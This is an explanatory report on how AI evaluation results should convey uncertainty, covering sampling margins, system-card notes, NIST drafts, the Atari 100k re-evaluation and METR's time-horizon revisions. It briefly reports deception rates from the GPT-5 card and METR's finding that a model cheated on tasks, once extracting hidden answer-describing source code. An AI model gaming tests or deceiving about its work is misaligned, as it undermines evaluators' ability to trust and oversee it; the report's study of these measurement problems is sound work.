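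Next, the note names the source of variation that the results leave out. "One prompt, one judge model, and intervals from repeated attempts only" is more useful than "results may vary." When evaluators don't average over choices such as the judge model or the temperature, Messing recommends that they report, alongside the estimate, how sensitive the result is to those choices. An outsider can rarely do this for an older report, and there is no typical value to use instead, because the effect varies widely. In Messing's own test on MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt, but he cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

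### A worst-case margin

The number of items is enough to put an upper limit on the sampling margin. The standard error of a rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is largest at p = ½, so the 95% margin is at most

1.96 × √(1/(4n)) = 0.98/√n

At any n, the endpoints of the 95% Wilson interval are also within 0.98/√n of the observed rate, because each is a value of p that lies exactly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) from that rate. On very small tests, though, even the Wilson interval can miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a more cautious margin of about 1.36/√n, which guarantees at least 95% coverage for any number of independent scores between 0 and 1.

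The limit of 0.98/√n also applies to partial credit and to averages over several runs, because a score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼. In both cases, n should be the number of items, not the total number of attempts. If items come in groups of equal size, using the number of groups as n covers even the extreme case where the model gets the same score on every item in a group.

Here is the limit for some of the tests to which the o1 card's lower-bound note applies:

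| Test in the o1 card | Items | Sampling margin at most |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems from OpenAI's job interviews | 18 | ±23 points |
| Expert knowledge of radiological and nuclear topics | 87 | ±11 points |
| Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 108 | ±9 points |
| Nuclear engineering | 222 | ±7 points |
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 | ±5 points |
| Programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 500 | ±4 points |

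Unlike the note, the margins show which results deserve more trust. They are also easy to apply to results reported only as bars in a chart or in a phrase like "performs similarly".

When a report gives both the rate and the number of items, an ordinary interval is better than the worst-case margin, particularly for rare behavior. For 20 cases in 1,000, the worst-case margin is 3.1 points, which gives a range of −1.1% to 5.1%. The Wilson interval for the same result is 1.3% to 3.1%.

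The label "worst case" can also mislead, because the margin covers only sampling error. A biased judge or an unlucky choice of prompt can shift the score by more than the margin, regardless of n. "Sampling margin at most ±9 points" is more accurate than "maximum error".

### Which conclusions survive

A stronger note ends by listing conclusions that readers should not draw and, ideally, those they still can. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), whose authors evaluated 14 AI models in over 500 benchmark runs, gives two examples of the first kind. It recommends against presenting the result of a single run as establishing a reliable capability. It also warns against inferring from a gain in accuracy that a model has become more reliable, since a model can score higher on average and still behave less consistently from run to run. For an older report,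 the note should identify the comparison readers are most likely to make and explain whether the data support it.

The worst-case margin can help here even when the report leaves out the number of items. Suppose two models took the same test, and their results are independent or tend to rise and fall together. The margin on the gap between them is then at most √2 × 0.98/√n. Setting this equal to the gap and solving for n gives the number of items at which the gap would be significant even in the worst case:

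n = 1.92/gap²

The GPT-5 card's tests of deception show how this works. OpenAI compares gpt-5-thinking with o3 on tasks that are impossible or lack necessary information:

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception about impossible coding tasks | 0.47 | 0.17 | 22 |
| Deception when browsing tools are broken | 0.61 | 0.11 | 8 |
| Deception about missing images | 0.87 | 0.09 | 4 |
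| Recognizing unanswerable questions (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 | 238 |

The normal approximation is rough below about 20 items, so the 4 and the 8 are better read as a couple of dozen. Any serious test probably has at least that many items, so a note can reasonably state that sampling error doesn't explain the drops in deception. Sampling error could explain the smaller gain on unanswerable questions unless the test had a few hundred questions. Neither conclusion accounts for errors in classifying responses as deceptive.

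### Rewriting a weak note

TroubleshootingBench, a test in the GPT-5 card, asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. It has 156 questions, three for each of 52 procedures. OpenAI calls gpt-5-thinking the strongest model on the test, with a lead of one percentage point over o3, which is between one and two right answers. The card's only caution about sampling error is a general one, several pages earlier, that the intervals may be too narrow.

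A stronger note, placed directly under the result, could read:

> This test has 156 questions, three on each of 52 laboratory procedures. The number of attempts per question is [number]. The intervals cover chance variation between attempts at these questions, but not variation from the choice of questions. When a score is used to estimate performance on similar questions, the margin from sampling questions is at most ±8 points if the questions are independent, and at most ±14 points if the three questions on a procedure always have the same result. Neither margin includes grading errors. The one-point difference between gpt-5-thinking and o3 does not show that either model is better at troubleshooting.

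The margin of ±8 points is 0.98/√156, and the margin of ±14 points is 0.98/√52. Readers could have calculated both from the card, and only the number of attempts has to come from OpenAI. Comparing results question by question could still detect a small difference, but in the worst case, confirming a one-point lead would take about 19,000 questions.

The rewritten note has about 90 words, which is long for a card with dozens of results. Most of it fits in a caption: "156 questions on 52 procedures; sampling margin at most ±14 points." A caption is also more likely to stay with the chart when somebody copies it.

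### What current guidance asks for

The most relevant US government guidance is NIST's AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the initial draft in its July 2026 guidance, so NIST had probably not published a final version by then.

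As Princeton University researchers describe it in their comment, the AI 800-2 draft covers most of what a stronger note needs. It distinguishes variation between a model's answers from variation between possible test items. It acknowledges that an analysis may leave out factors that can change the results, such as prompt format. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item, and it asks them to qualify their claims. The researchers want NIST to also recommend that reports show how much the results on each task vary between runs.

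The Network's guidance is less useful for this purpose. It advises evaluators to consider the number of test items when they choose a benchmark, but it explicitly excludes interpreting results and testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The Apollo Research tests, whose rates appear without intervals in the o1 system card, are of this second kind.

A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), comes close to endorsing notes without intervals. It proposes a template for documents that developers publish about their models. The template's evaluation section "should" communicate the limitations of the tests, which in standards language is a recommendation, but confidence intervals and the size of the test dataset are optional. A developer could therefore follow every recommendation on evaluation with a general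 note on limitations, without reporting an interval or the number of test items that would let readers calculate one.

This is hard to justify, since Amironesei and Dunietz themselves explain that such figures help readers judge whether a result is stable enough to support a decision about using the model. The template has to suit every kind of AI model, and developers may want to keep some details of their tests private, so there are reasons to keep requirements light. But a count of test items takes a few characters and rarely reveals anything sensitive. NIST plans to submit the final text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards, so the choice between "should" and "may" could affect many future reports.

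Reporting standards can also help with existing reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to reports that three developers published in the spring of 2025, before the standard came out.

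Reviewers could score an older report's treatment of uncertainty out of one point. They would give the full point for a clearly labeled interval, and half a point for a note that gives the number of items, the missing sources of variation and a worst-case margin. They would give nothing for a general warning that results may vary or may be a lower bound, because readers could assume that without being told.

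## Re-issuing published results: Atari 100k and METR's time horizons

An interval added to an older report helps only readers who find it and can tell which figure it belongs to. Two public revisions show how evaluators can re-issue results and what can go wrong: a 2021 re-evaluation of algorithms that learn to play Atari games, and a series of changes METR, the non-profit evaluator, made in early 2026 to its estimates of how long a task AI models can complete.

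### Retraining the Atari algorithms

The Atari 100k benchmark compares reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a program by trial and error. It uses 26 video games and allows only two to three hours of play on each. Researchers scale the scores so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches an average human. They train a program from scratch several times on each game, average the scores from these runs, and usually report the median of the 26 averages. Each run is expensive, so most papers report only three or five per game.

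Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each game. They had the original code for three but wrote their own versions of DER and OTR. Including a second version of DrQ and an extra 100 runs of DER per game, they made 18,200 training runs, which took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of processor time.

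They then drew small random samples from these runs to see how much a median from a few runs would vary. Some published medians were far too high or too low. DER may even be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. Estimating the median precisely would take 50 to 100 runs per game, which is too many for most research projects.

Confidence intervals alone would not have corrected every comparison. CURL's published score was the highest of ten evaluations made during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's.

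For three other benchmarks, they used only stored runs, most of which came from the original researchers. The benchmarks were Atari with much longer training, Procgen (16 varied games) and the DeepMind Control Suite (simulated robots).

### The stratified bootstrap and the interquartile mean

The intervals come from a stratified bootstrap, which keeps every game and resamples the runs within each one 50,000 times. They therefore reflect variation between training runs but not the choice of games. Resampling the games as well made the intervals much wider.

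Agarwal and colleagues checked the coverage against 200 runs of DER. The intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three, partly because resampling so few runs understates the variance.

They also recommended replacing the median with the interquartile mean. To calculate it, an analyst pools the scores from all runs and games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, that leaves 130 of 260 scores. A few extreme games can dominate an ordinary mean but not the interquartile mean, which also has a much narrower confidence interval than the median. Another weakness of the median is that it wouldn't change even if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games.

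The new measure can also change the ranking. On the longer Atari benchmark, the order of the algorithms depended on whether Agarwal and colleagues used the median or the interquartile mean. Anyone who re-issues an older table should therefore first add intervals to the original measure. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a lead disappeared because it was uncertain or because the measure changed.

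### Which improvements became doubtful

| Earlier result | What the re-evaluation found |
|---|---|
| CURL beats DER on Atari 100k | DER is better when both follow the same scoring rules |
| M-IQN beats Rainbow on the longer Atari benchmark | The intervals overlap heavily |
| C51 is much better than DQN on the same benchmark | The intervals overlap when DQN uses a newer training method |
| New methods beat older ones on the DeepMind Control Suite | Most don't consistently rank above the methods they claimed to beat |
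| UCB-DrAC beats PLR on Procgen | UCB-DrAC wins about 40% to 50% of comparisons |

The evidence against CURL's lead is the strongest, because it comes from 100 runs of each algorithm and identifies the cause of the error. The overlapping intervals are weaker evidence, since overlap doesn't prove a tie. A doubtful improvement may still be real. For example, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game but became significant with more.

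The Procgen percentages estimate how often a random run of one method beats a random run of the other on a random game. Agarwal and colleagues estimated only 50% to 70% for many claimed improvements. But a method that wins 60% of such comparisons may be reliably better by a small amount, so 60% doesn't mean that the claim has a 40% chance of being false.

The researchers released their individual runs and rliable, a software library for calculating the intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, whose title echoes theirs, uses a similar bootstrap for agents that operate apps. Papers on reinforcement learning still cite the work, including *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), but citations don't show how many researchers now publish intervals or individual runs. The corrected comparisons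 appeared in a new paper, so people who open only the original papers can easily miss them.

### METR's new version

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. If t is the length of a task, METR estimates the chance of success as

1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The intervals come from resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts. Unlike the Atari intervals, they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

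In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and different software for running them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It labeled the old estimates "TH1" and the new ones "TH1.1", and plotted them in different colors. For seven models, a table gives both values:

| Model | TH1, with 95% interval (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Distance moved toward the old limit |
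|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 | 62% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 | 13% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 | 114% |
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 | 56% |

The last column uses a logarithmic scale, and 100% means the new value is exactly on the edge of the old interval. Six of the seven new values are inside the old intervals, and GPT-4 (1106) is below the lower limit of its interval. METR is therefore accurate in saying that new estimates "generally" lie within the old intervals.

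However, this is a weak test of whether the revision mattered. The old intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but the new version kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, some with changes, so the estimates should have moved much less than the intervals allow.

METR used a more sensitive test to compare the two software systems. It ran five models on the old tasks with both systems and compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, even though all five models' new horizons were inside their old intervals.

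METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed substantial changes to their harness, and some had been too far behind the best models at release to affect the trend. These reasons don't depend on whether a new score would have been convenient, but the gaps still make comparisons difficult. In the January table, GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model, had only its old value of 173. Comparing 214 with 173 would suggest that the later model was worse, but it was ahead when both were tested on the old version.

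The revision also shortened METR's estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double among models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% faster progress, but a 21% shorter doubling time means a growth rate about 26% higher. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence of a stable trend than it seems, because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the earliest points strongly influence a trend line.

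### The March correction

On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. The software had penalized large values of β, which made each curve fall too slowly as tasks got longer. For strong models, this inflated the time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. It tended to reduce the horizon for weak models, so the mistake exaggerated the growth between the two.

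METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 20, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The correction needed no new tests, and the post compares the original and corrected values for all the models.

The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows what a complete version record could look like. Aigazine's news item *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record* gives the first confidence interval, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a blog post by a METR employee on Planned Obsolescence, gives the corrected one.

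| Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Reason for the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 20, 2026 | About 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | First estimate |
| March 3, 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Corrected calculation |

The estimate fell by 17%, which moved it only about a fifth of the way to the old lower limit. The upper limit fell by a third, so updating only the estimate would have left a seriously outdated interval beside it.

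METR's public record is good but incomplete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that tracks its estimates, offers versions 1.0 and 1.1 with links to code and data, along with a dated list of updates. The March 3 entry reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" but doesn't give the size of the change. METR kept the label 1.1 for the corrected figures, so "Claude Opus 4.6, version 1.1" can refer to an estimate of either 14.5 or 12 hours. A new label, such as 1.1.1, would have prevented this ambiguity.

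### Choices outside the interval

In the March post, METR also tested other ways to calculate the horizons. Opus 4.6's estimate fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available tasks, and to 7 hours 38 minutes when it adjusted for errors in the estimated task lengths. METR concludes that estimates from reasonable alternative methods generally stay within the very wide intervals.

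But several choices can push an estimate in the same direction. When METR made both changes together, four versions of the calculation gave between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes. These results are close to the lower limit of 5.3 hours (about 5 hours 18 minutes), and two are just below it. METR stresses that the adjustment for task length is very uncertain, so these figures work better as a sensitivity test than as replacement estimates.

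A later evaluation involved a choice with a much larger effect. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
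|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The interval from 5 to 40 hours covers the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts, but only when cheating counts as failure. It excludes both of the other estimates. A single range from 5 to 11,400 hours wouldn't help, because the three rows measure different things. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removes all the data for several long tasks, so the 71-hour estimate comes from a different mix of tasks.

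A re-issue should list results scored under different rules in separate rows, each labeled with its scoring rule. If an older report counted cheating as success, its score isn't comparable with one produced under METR's usual rule, regardless of their confidence intervals.

### How to re-issue a result

Taken together, the two cases suggest this procedure:

1. Keep the original figure next to the revised one, including any interval that it had.
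2. Give each revision a date and its own version label, and state the reason and the size of the change.
3. Publish the code and the most detailed data that can be released, so that others can check the new figures.
4. Recalculate every row for which the data survive, and give a reason for each row left out.
5. Restate every conclusion that no longer holds, and put a notice on the original report.

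Publishing the data has already helped with METR's results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, re-analyzed the public figures, and a statistician who works with METR replied that they had recently built a similar model. The discussion also showed that the public data include only one human time per task, which isn't enough to estimate how noisy those times are.

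The notice matters because other people copy the figures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its values directly from METR. Somebody has to update such a page before it shows a correction, and readers can check the version label to see whether that has happened.

Adding intervals to only some rows of a results table can mislead readers even if every interval is correct. Suppose a developer's report compares its model with an equally good competitor on 20 tests, and the developer's model wins ten by chance. If the developer adds intervals only to the ten losses, nearly all of them will be statistically insignificant, while the ten wins will still look like real advantages.

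Selective reruns also bias the scores. Suppose each score has a standard error of 4 points, and an evaluator repeats a test only when the score is below the model's true average. Even if the evaluator always publishes the new result, the published scores will be 1.6 points too high on average, because only low scores are replaced. To avoid this, an evaluator who can't repeat every test should choose which to repeat at random or by a rule that ignores their results.

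### Re-running or re-analyzing

Re-analysis applies a new calculation to the stored results, so it still describes the model that the evaluators tested. It takes little enough effort to cover every row, as METR's March correction did. Re-running the evaluation produces new evidence and may be the only option if the original data are lost or too sparse. For example, stored results from three or five runs could not have shown how much the published Atari medians varied.

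But a rerun doesn't reproduce the original result. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same random seeds, which are meant to fix the program's random choices, and the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Their rewritten versions of DER and OTR may also differ from the originals in ways that affect performance.

Commercial language models are harder to rerun because outsiders can't retrain them. If the developer has retired the model, re-analysis is the only option. If it has changed the model but kept the name, a rerun measures the new version, so the result should have its own row and date and shouldn't replace the old score.

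Estimating a retired model's new score from the changes in other models' scores is unreliable. When METR compared its old and new software systems on the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon was 35% lower on the new system and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 34% higher. Much of this may be chance, but there is no common factor to apply to a retired model.

Evaluators can sometimes avoid the problem by testing a model before it is retired. METR did this with o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4, although it had to run the new tasks on the old software, an exception it marked in a footnote. For models that are no longer available, the original value should stay in the table under its old version label, with an interval calculated from whatever data survive.
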